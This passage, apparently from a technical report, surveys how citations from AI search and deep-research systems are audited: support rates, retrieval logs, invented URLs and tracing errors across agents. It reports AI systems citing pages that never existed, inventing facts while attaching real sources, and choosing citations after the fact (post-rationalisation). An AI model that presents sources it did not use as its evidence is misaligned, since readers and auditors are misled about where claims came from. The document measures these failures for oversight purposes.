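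Researchers can correct for this if they measure the judge's errors. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, did so in a study of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above many search results. Their judge, an open model called HallOumi, found that the cited pages supported 47.1% of statements. On a sample of 100 statements, it accepted 76.1% of those that people considered supported, and 9.1% of those that people considered unsupported. If *p* is the true share of supported statements, the judge should report

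0.471 = 0.761 × *p* + 0.091 × (1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 56.7%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%, mostly because 100 statements are too few to measure the judge's errors precisely. An organisation that fills the support field automatically should make the same correction before it reports an overall rate, using several hundred hand-labelled claims of its own. The correction doesn't reveal which individual verdicts are wrong, so important claims still need a person to check them.

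A judge also needs access to the source. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that stronger models such as GPT-5 found more than 80% of misquoted or misrepresented sources in legal texts, while weaker ones found about half. No model could reliably detect wrong page references, because the page numbers of many court decisions are available only in subscription databases. A record should mark such checks as impossible, because marking them as failures would confuse errors in the text with sources the judge couldn't access.

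### Fourteen models writing research reports

A *deep research agent* is a system of one or more models that searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested such reports from 14 models. The 130 research queries came from two existing benchmarks, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, and covered topics that require several sources.

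Their software first extracts the citations from a report and pairs each with the sentences it appears to cover. It does this with fixed rules, without a language model. It then fetches each cited page and applies three tests:

- The *link test* checks whether the address returns accessible content.
- In the *relevance test*, a model judge decides whether the page is on the same topic as the claim.
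- In the *support test*, a model judge decides whether the page supports the specific facts in the claim.

Leung and colleagues, who used the same software, illustrate the difference between the last two tests with an example. A report states that a Taylor series is a finite sum and cites an online calculus textbook. The link works and the textbook covers Taylor series, so the citation passes the first two tests. It fails the third because the textbook defines Taylor series as infinite sums.

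| Model | Queries with a cited report | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
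| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

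The eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had working links in more than 94% of cases and relevant pages in more than 80%, but only 39% to 77% of their claims passed the support test. A reader who clicks a few links and finds pages on the right topic therefore still knows little about whether those pages support the claims. The three open models often failed to produce a cited report at all. Newer models sometimes did worse than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

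Onweller and colleagues also varied how much searching two of the models could do. A *tool call* is a single action such as running a search or opening a page. The table shows the share of claims that passed the support test.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
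| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, but support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The "approximately 42%" drop that the paper reports is the average of these two, so it is also in percentage points. Most of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150.

Onweller and colleagues interpret this as information overload, in which a model that has read more pages is worse at matching each fact to the right source. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't give the number of citations at each depth or any margins of error. Claude's percentages at 10 calls could come from a sample of only 39 citations, which would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. GPT-5.4's overall fall is probably too large to be due to chance, but the small differences between neighbouring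 rows may be.

### How the scoring rules affect these results

Several rules in *Cited but Not Verified* lower the support rate. The most important is probably that the judge compares a claim with one source at a time. In the five-sentence note on Example Corp, neither company's filing alone supports the comparison of their revenues, so both citations would fail. Only three of the six claim-source pairs would pass, so the note would score 50%, although it has 80% recall and 83% precision under ALCE.

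This rule could also explain part of the decline with more searching. A model that has read many pages can combine more of them in one sentence, and each source would then fail on its own even if the sources together supported the sentence. Running ALCE's joint test on the same reports would help separate this effect from real errors.

The software applies a citation at the end of a passage to the last sentence and to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no citation of its own. If a paragraph has four sentences and one citation at the end, the software pairs each sentence with that source. This fits the common habit of citing once for several related claims. But if the writer meant the citation only for the last sentence, the other three may fail the check as if they had a bad citation, when they are actually missing one.

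The judge scores a claim 0 if the page contradicts it, if the page doesn't mention it, or if the verdict is uncertain. A 48% support rate therefore doesn't mean that the sources contradict the other 52% of claims. A provenance record can easily store these outcomes separately, and an auditor would want it to, because a contradicted claim usually needs correcting while an uncertain verdict needs a second look.

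Truncating the source can have a similar effect. For the relevance test, the judge receives only the first 5,000 characters of a page (roughly 800 words). The paper doesn't state whether this limit also applies to the support test. If it does, a claim that rests on a table near the end of a long document would fail even if it were accurate. *ALiiCE* describes the same problem with older entailment models, whose input limit may be too short for all the passages a sentence cites.

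Truncating what the writing model receives can change the quality of the report itself. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) gave a small model 400, 800, 1,200 or 1,500 characters of each source while it wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions. Between the shortest and longest extracts, the share of cited claims that passed an entailment test rose from 45% to 58% when the model used sources from its own search, and from 37% to 58% when Chaganti supplied the papers that human researchers had cited. Most of the gain came from increasing the extracts from 400 to 800 characters. Supplying the correct papers evidently did little to improve support when the model could read only their first few lines.

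Onweller and colleagues don't name the judge that scored the citations. They reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts to calibrate it, but don't report how often they agreed with it. If the judge accepted good citations at least as readily as bad ones, a model's score can't be higher than the share of its good citations that the judge accepted. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8%, so the judge must have accepted at least about 77% of its good citations. If the judge was equally strict with GPT-5.4, which scored 47.7%, then at most 62% of that model's citations were good under the study's rules. An overly strict judge therefore can't explain all the failures, although the rules might explain many of them.

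The overall rates are also based on less data than the number of queries suggests. Every success rate in the table is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which is more consistent with 30 queries per model than with 130.

Few results exist for slightly newer models. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports citation faithfulness scores of 0.42 for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 0.53 for Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking on scientific questions. These look similar to the scores of earlier models in *Cited but Not Verified*, but the questions and scoring differ, so the comparison doesn't show whether support has improved.

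### Three studies of one product

Three groups tested Google's AI Overviews in 2026 and reported that the sources supported 89%, 67% and 47% of claims or statements, which illustrates how much the method matters.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days and obtained 7,583 overviews, mostly about sport, entertainment, business and science. They used one model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and to compare each claim with the full text of the pages that the overview cited. The model classified 84.6% of claims as directly supported and another 4.4% as supported in broader terms. It classified 7.0% as not mentioned on any cited page, 2.7% as contradicted by a page, and 1.4% as claims on which the pages conflicted. Xu and colleagues call the last three groups, which make up 11.0% of claims, unsupported.

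Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, ran its test at the request of *The New York Times*. Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual queries with known answers. Agnoli and colleagues used 3,611 health questions written to resemble conversations with a chatbot. In one of their examples, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview included advice to keep the child awake. None of the pages cited for that advice contained it.

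| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | March to April 2026 | Early 2026 | September 2026 |
| Questions | Trending searches | Short factual questions | Health questions, 44 words on average |
| Unit | Single claim | Sentence | Paragraph or bullet point |
| Source text the judge could use | Full text of every page cited in the overview | Only the passages that Google's links pointed to | Full text of the pages cited for that statement |
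| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi++ | HallOumi |
| Supported | 89.0% | 67% | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

The subject of the questions doesn't explain the gap between the highest and lowest figures. In Xu and colleagues' study, health had the most support of any category, at 94.8%, though it contained only 74 overviews. Question difficulty may explain some of the gap. Agnoli and colleagues found support for 52.2% of statements on their simplest questions and 46.3% on their most complex, before correction. Google may also have changed the product between April and September.

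The choice of eligible sources probably matters more. Suppose an overview makes two claims and cites a different page for each, but swaps the citations. Xu and colleagues would count both claims as supported because the evidence is somewhere among the cited pages, while Agnoli and colleagues would count neither. Agnoli's rule is right for a provenance record, which has to link each claim to its own source. Xu's rule is better for finding claims that have no basis in any cited page. Oumi's rule is narrower in another way, because a claim fails if its evidence is on the right page but outside the passage that Google's link highlights.

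The judges also differ in how strict they are. HallOumi disagreed with people on 19 of Agnoli and colleagues' 100 hand-checked statements, and in 16 of those it rejected a statement that people accepted. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared several judges with two annotators and found that Grok 4.1 Fast agreed least with the annotators and tended to be lenient. Xu and colleagues used a version of that model, and people agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked. But the sample had 20 verdicts from each of the five categories, so only 20 tested the "direct support" label that the model gave to 85% of claims. If even a few percent of those labels were wrong, the share of unsupported claims would be noticeably higher.

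Xu and colleagues may have wrongly counted some claims as unsupported. They didn't collect the text of social media posts and videos, so they counted a claim that relied on one of these as unsupported unless another cited page supported it. If every such claim was supported, the unsupported rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Weather queries scored particularly badly because the forecast on the cited page had often changed by the time the researchers saved it. A system that stores a copy of the page when it answers would avoid this problem.

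The studies also treat missing citations differently. Agnoli and colleagues' rate of 47.1% covers only statements with a citation that they could check. Another 4,996 statements, about a fifth of the total, made factual claims without a citation. Counting these as failures, as ALCE's recall would, lowers the rate to 33% before any correction for the judge's errors. A system could raise its score on cited statements by removing doubtful citations, so an audit should report both figures.

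The same results look worse when reported per answer than per claim, because a single unsupported claim is enough for an answer to fail. Xu and colleagues found that 42% of overviews had support for every claim. Overviews contained about 13 claims on average. If each claim had an independent 89% chance of support, only about 22% of overviews would be fully supported, so unsupported claims must cluster in certain overviews. Oumi's figure is 39%, but that is the share of overviews that were both fully supported and correct.

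The share of answers that their cited sources support can be lower than the share that are correct. Oumi found that 91% of the overviews it could assess contained the correct answer. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy improved when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers without full support in the linked sources rose from 37% to 56%. These percentages depend on Oumi's strict rule about highlighted passages, and Oumi checked the judge by hand on only 25 overviews.

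Agnoli and colleagues tested whether overviews with more supported statements were also more accurate. They used GPT-4.1 to grade each overview for accuracy and completeness against criteria that physicians had written for the question. The share of supported statements had almost no correlation with these grades (0.01), and overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest. One possible explanation is that Gemini wrote many of the answers from parametric memory and found sources for them afterwards. Testing this would require comparing the overviews with Gemini's answers to the same questions without retrieval, which Agnoli and colleagues didn't do.

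## Following a source through retrieval and several agents

A support check requires the source text that the model received. A citation doesn't show which part of the cited page that was, and the page may have changed or disappeared by the time an auditor repeats the check. The auditor therefore needs a *retrieval record*, the part of the provenance record that stores a system's searches and their results.

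### What the record has to hold

Suppose an analyst asks, "How did Example Corp do last quarter?" and the system finds the company's filing. The contents below are again invented.

| Field | Content | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Query | "Example Corp Q4 2025 revenue filing" | The auditor repeats a different search |
| Ranked results | Ten addresses in order, with scores; the filing came third | Nobody can tell whether the system missed a better source or found it and ignored it |
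| Passage shown | The top 20 rows of the income statement | The filing supports the figure, but the model may never have seen that part |
| Time | 3 April 2026, 14:02 UTC | The auditor can't match the answer to what was online then |
| Document version | The original filing, not the amended one of 20 March | A figure from the wrong version looks correct |
| Stored copy or hash | The file, and a fingerprint computed from it | The auditor has to trust whatever the address shows today |

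The record should include the search query because systems rarely search for the user's own words. For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read the data ChatGPT's servers send to the browser during an answer, which usually includes the search queries. With GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, no query they could see exactly matched the user's question. When the question was in Chinese, about two-thirds of runs searched only in English.

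Repeating the right query doesn't recover the results either. Jiang and colleagues asked each question 20 times, and any two runs shared only about 30% of their candidate pages. More than 40% of the pages appeared in just one run. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) describes the same problem with a commercial search service, whose results change as the web changes and the company updates its ranking. It recommends saving the raw responses so that others can replay them.

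A company that searches its own documents has more control, but its rankings can change when it replaces its *embedding model*, which turns text into vectors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the model's version, because similarity scores from different embedding models aren't comparable. It also recommends recording the access filter, which limits the documents the system was allowed to search.

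The simplest way to preserve the passage is to log its text. *ragR* (2026), a software package for retrieval-augmented generation, can save the question, the full prompt, the retrieved passages and their identifiers, the model names and the time. An auditor could then see exactly what the model received even if the original documents were gone. The listed fields don't include similarity scores or a document version, so the log would be less useful for explaining why the system chose those passages.

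### Why fetching the page again is not enough

In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) tried to fetch 4,795 web addresses from ExpertQA, a dataset in which experts had judged whether sources supported claims in AI-written answers. A simple program received status code 200, which signals success, from 52% of them. According to automatic labels, 23% of those responses lacked the page's main content. Some were tests to keep out bots, and others were empty page frames that only a browser can fill. The program therefore obtained usable text from about 40% of the sources.

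These failures can look like changes in the source. If an auditor treats every successful response as the real page, 21.9% of the citations appear to have silently lost their evidence. When Zhang excluded the unusable responses, the figure fell to 5.8%. An audit should therefore record what each fetch returned.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit changes it. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compares hashes of pages' readable text to check whether cited pages changed between daily samples. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) summarises earlier research in which more than 75% of scholarly references to web pages led to content that had since changed. Zhang's 5.8% comes from different pages, but it suggests that the relevant evidence often survives such changes. A hash can't show which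 edits affected the claim, so an auditor needs a stored copy of the page.

### Invented and dead addresses

Sometimes a system cites a web page that never existed, so there is nothing to store. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses in reports that ten commercial systems had written for DeepResearch Bench. If an address failed to load, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classified an address with a saved copy as stale and one without as hallucinated, meaning that it probably never existed. They didn't count pages that refused access, since sites often block automated visitors.

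| System | Addresses | Failed to load | Probably invented | Once existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
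| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Taken together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, and the other eight systems invented 4.8%. But Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems, so the gap may be due more to Gemini's agent than to deep research in general. All ten systems are now old, and Onweller and colleagues found working links in more than 94% of cases for newer models from the same three companies.

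Rao and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, but they could be too high or too low. The archive has missed many real pages, and a dead page that it missed counts as invented. Zhang requested random, non-existent pages from many websites and found that 13.1% of the sites that answered returned status code 200, so an invented address on such a site would count as working. With a retrieval record, an auditor can instead look up whether the system ever received the address from a search.

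Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool called urlhealth, which performs the same two checks, and let the models revise their citations before finishing. On 435 questions from ExpertQA, the share of addresses that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1's final rate is 2.4% in a more detailed breakdown in the paper, perhaps because the breakdown includes addresses the model proposed and later dropped. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, most of which were probably live or blocked. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged, in some cases for up to 14 rounds.

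The experiment didn't test whether the sources supported the claims. Replacing a dead link after writing the claim also risks post-rationalisation, which means citing a source that fits the claim but wasn't used to write it. The record should keep the original address and mark the new one as a replacement.

### Several versions of one document

A page can load and support the claim but still be the wrong version. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch, a machine learning library. One of its components gained a setting called "bias" in version 2.1, with a default of True. When someone asks for the default in version 2.0, ordinary retrieval ranks the 2.0 page last of seven, below the pages for later versions. The version number is a small part of the query, and the pages are otherwise nearly identical.

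A model that relies on those results will probably answer "True", although version 2.0 has no such setting. If it cites the 2.1 page, a support check that looks only for the default value will pass. The auditor can catch the error only if the binding records the version for both the claim and the source. A date isn't a reliable substitute, since Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day.

Some facts about versions don't appear in any single document. Stuhlmann and colleagues give the example of finding when a feature called NVFP4 KV Cache was added to another software package. The documentation for release candidate 6 of version 1.2.0 describes the feature and the documentation for release candidate 5 doesn't, but neither mentions the change. A record for the claim "added in release candidate 6" therefore needs both versions of the documentation as sources.

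VersionRAG stores the order of versions and restricts each search to the version in the question. It also compares consecutive versions in advance and saves a description of each change. It was tested on 869 questions about software documentation and 547 about amended British laws. Storing the versions and restricting the search raised accuracy by 21 to 47 percentage points over ordinary retrieval, and the full system reached up to 94.4% accuracy on the software questions. Most of the question types were designed to require knowledge of versions, so the gain on everyday questions would be smaller.

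An organisation can get much of this benefit without the whole system. A plain filter on version labels scored 85.5%, about the same as VersionRAG without its stored changes (86.1%). The stored changes helped most with facts not stated in any document, adding 21 to 36 points.

### Auditing a product from outside

Outside auditors usually don't have a company's retrieval records. Many instead send questions through the company's programming interface (API), which is easy to automate, and assume that the consumer product behaves similarly. Jiang and colleagues tested this assumption for ChatGPT by asking each of 80 questions 20 times in the product and 20 times through OpenAI's API.

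The API's citations included only 12% to 13% of the pages that ChatGPT cited, and 23% to 24% of the websites. Adding every page that the API's search returned and up to five pages of Google results raised this to only 26% to 28% of the pages and about half of the websites. Part of the gap comes from the researchers' definition of a citation, which includes supporting pages that ChatGPT attaches to a reference but doesn't always display.

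Other studies found similar gaps. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 multiple-choice questions about bias and safety to GPT-5.3 Instant through both the chat interface and the API. Of all the pages that either version cited for a question, both cited only 4%. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, ChatGPT cited 641 websites in English alone, while GPT-5.4 mini, accessed through the API, cited 31 in the entire audit. It searched in only half of its requests. ChatGPT may have been running a different model, so the interface may not explain the whole difference.

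Random variation probably explains some of these gaps. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, reports that the websites in repeated answers from ChatGPT's own interface overlapped by only 26%. A good audit would therefore compare the product's repeated answers with each other as well as with the API's answers.

Citation scores from an API still shouldn't be presented as scores for the product. The same limit applies to the results for the 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified*, which Onweller and colleagues ran in their own research agent. An auditor of ChatGPT has to collect answers from ChatGPT itself, repeat each question and check which model replied. In two of Jiang and colleagues' sessions, the product switched to a fallback model without notice. They also couldn't see the search queries in 261 of 1,600 runs with GPT-5.3 Instant, so a complete audit would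 need OpenAI's own logs.

### Testing each agent against its own inputs

A deep research system may pass a source through several models before it reaches the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, used logs from three open-source systems, MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q, to find where errors began. Each system divides the work among *agents*, model runs with their own instructions and inputs. A *searcher* extracts or summarises web pages, a *researcher* turns the results into notes with citations, and an *orchestrator* assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a *reporter* that drafts the chapters.

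Instead of scoring only the final report, Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output with what that agent received. They assume for the moment that the inputs are correct, so an agent doesn't get the blame for repeating an earlier mistake. A model judge tests each sentence in five steps:

1. It extracts every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If these don't fully support it, the error is a *hallucination*.
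2. It identifies which of those passages have citations.
3. It removes the passages without citations and tests support again. If the sentence now fails, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
4. It identifies the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is *uncited output*.
5. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence, and tests support once more. If the sentence fails, the error is *insufficient citations*. Otherwise, the sentence is correct.

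Suppose a researcher's note on Example Corp reads, "Revenue was $4.2 billion [filing]. Net income was $0.8 billion [press release]. Revenue should grow in 2026." The orchestrator could make each kind of error from this note:

| Error | Sentence in the report | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Revenue was a record $4.2 billion [filing] | "Record" isn't in the note |
| Uncited input reliance | Revenue should grow in 2026 [filing] | The note has no source for this |
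| Uncited output | Revenue was $4.2 billion | The orchestrator dropped the citation |
| Insufficient citations | Net income was $0.8 billion on revenue of $4.2 billion [filing] | The press release is missing |

The last sentence might still pass an ordinary support check, because the filing probably includes the net income too. The local test measures whether the agent carried its evidence forward correctly, not whether the cited source happens to support the claim.

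Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 research questions and sampled up to 10 sentences per agent for each question.

| System | Agent | Model or service | Outputs with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher, extracts from one page | Tavily | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summary of several pages | Tavily | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% |
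| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, extracts from one page | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summary of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summary of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
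| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one page at a time made errors in at most 15% of cases, usually far fewer. Combining several sources was much harder, even for the same service in AI-Q. The choice of model also seems to matter. TrajectoryKit, which uses a small model throughout, did badly at the final stage, where the other two systems use stronger models. Nobody has yet tested this by running one system with different models in the same role.

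### Tracing an error back to its origin

Many intermediate sentences never reach the reader, so Hirsch and colleagues also worked backwards from the final report. They first found the sentences that failed the ordinary recall test. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. They then tested each failed sentence against the inputs of the orchestrator that wrote it. If the sentence failed again, they attributed the error to the orchestrator and stopped. If it passed, they moved to the agent that had written the supporting passage and repeated the test, until they found an error or reached an original web page.

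In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began at the orchestrator and 14.8% at the researcher. About 31% of all the errors were hallucinations, and most of the rest were problems with citations. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator caused 52.6% of the errors and the reporter 47.4%. The orchestrator caused all of TrajectoryKit's errors, and 95% of these were hallucinations, often precise statistics that the cited source didn't contain.

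AI-Q's researcher makes errors in 70.8% of its sentences but causes few of the final errors, partly because the orchestrator doesn't use everything in the notes. The stopping rule also lowers the researcher's share. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the figure's citation, the trace attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% therefore reflects where the trace first found an error, and fixing the orchestrator could expose more errors from the researcher.

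The judge is only moderately reliable. For 50 sentences from AI-Q, two people chose labels independently and a third settled disagreements. The judge's label matched the human label exactly in 76% of cases, with a margin of error of about 12 points. The judge and the annotators chose the same supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences, and a wrong passage can send the trace to the wrong agent. The results are useful for finding weak parts of a system, but a person should check an individual trace before relying on it.

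Hirsch and colleagues used the findings to make two separate changes to AI-Q and tested them on 50 questions. One change gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes. The other added an instruction to the orchestrator's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
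| Original extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Both changes raised recall by about 5 points without noticeably affecting the quality of the reports. The recall figures have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the true gains could be much smaller or larger. After the instruction was added, uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, which is good evidence that the instruction affected the problem it was meant to fix.

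### Errors that only the log shows

In one AI-Q report, the orchestrator wrote that the US Space Force planned to put tracking data from the region around the Moon into shared databases. It cited real articles, but none mentioned this plan. An auditor with only the report would probably blame the orchestrator. The log shows the search service had invented the plan while summarising several pages. The researcher repeated it and attached the pages' URLs, and the orchestrator summarised the researcher accurately.

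Another case shows how rewriting can hide an error. A researcher agent invented commands for scheduling computing resources on Google's cloud service and cited Google's real documentation for them. The orchestrator reduced the commands to a vague remark about "managed capabilities", which a reader would find harder to recognise as false.

The log can also expose a problem when the citation looks good. One orchestrator described a study of how much Japanese consumers would pay for safer food. Some details in its sentence weren't in anything it had received, although the cited study does discuss some of them. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that these details came from the model's parametric memory, so a claim could pass a support check even if the model didn't take it from the retrieved text.

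These checks are possible only if the log contains the text at every stage. TrajectoryKit's search tool returned short extracts from web pages, but the researchers had no copy of the full pages, so they had to leave those extracts out of the audit.

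## Checking whether the cited source produced the claim

A log can show which passages a model received, but not which of them affected a claim. To fill in the use field in the record for Example Corp's revenue, someone has to experiment on the model.

Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful citation. If a model makes a statement *s* and cites a document *a*, the citation is faithful when:

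- the model received *a* among its retrieved documents;
- *a* supports *s*;
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

The retrieval log shows whether the model received the document, and a support check shows whether the document supports the claim. In the record, "use" means that the document had a causal effect on the claim. A document can have this effect without supporting the claim, as when a model misreads a filing and writes the wrong figure.

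Wallat and colleagues derive two testable predictions. If researchers change the relevant facts in a document the model used, the model should change its statement or rely on something else. If they add irrelevant text to the input and the answer stays the same, the citations should also stay the same.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested the prediction about irrelevant text on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They gave it real search questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. The model marked the exact words that each citation covered, usually a short phrase such as "Emperor penguin".

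The researchers then copied the phrase "Emperor penguin" to the end of a passage on another subject and ran the model again. The added phrase doesn't make that passage evidence about penguins, so if the model cited it for the phrase anyway, they took this as a sign that the model had chosen its source after the answer (post-rationalisation).

| Passage that received the phrase | Model cited it for the phrase |
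|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but never cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The 12% is 116 of the 936 reruns in which the model repeated the original phrase. The model repeated it in only 63% to 70% of all reruns, because changing the input can change the answer.

The 57% is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation in an experiment on one model from 2024. It doesn't estimate how often the model's ordinary citations point to sources it didn't use. Other researchers sometimes misinterpret the figure. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a paper on trustworthy AI systems, says that up to 57% of citations in current systems are post-rationalised, and the wording of the abstract by Wallat and colleagues encourages this reading.

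### Adding a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited a passage about Ledger that mentions the role. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

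Their main improvement was a control without planted words. Some citations might move simply because the researchers changed the input, so Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate at which the model cites the same passage when nothing is planted in it:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

When the words are added to a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited for the claim, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the words restores the original input, and because the model always picked the most likely next token, it reproduces its original answer and citations. The table gives the results for this version of the test.

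| Dataset | Claims tested | Citation moved to the planted passage |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 864 | 2.9% |

Without the planted words, the models also rarely cited a passage from a different question, doing so in 17 of 7,625 cases.

The control mattered most when the planted passage was one that the model already cited for another sentence. When Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, the model cited the planted passage in 79% to 90% of cases. This high rate doesn't show post-rationalisation, because they had chosen passages that the model already cited. Without planted words the rate was 100%, so planting them lowered it. When they counted only citations attached to the claim in question, the planted words had an effect of 11 to 20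 percentage points, though three of the four datasets had too few questions for a precise estimate. Wallat and colleagues looked for a citation attached to the original phrase, so their 55% probably doesn't have the same flaw.

The gap between 57% and 14% on similar questions probably has several causes. Khan and Bhuyan counted all reruns, including those where the original words didn't reappear. If the 57% leaves those out, as the 12% does, counting them would lower it to between 36% and 40%. Khan and Bhuyan also allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the planted passage could be cited only if it replaced the original source. Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the planted one and keep the original. The models differ too, so neither number is a general rate of post-rationalisation.

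### Training for correct answers

Developers now train many search agents with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and a program rewards the correct ones. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this training also improves citations. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three agents that other groups had trained from it, and gave all four models the same passages and prompt.

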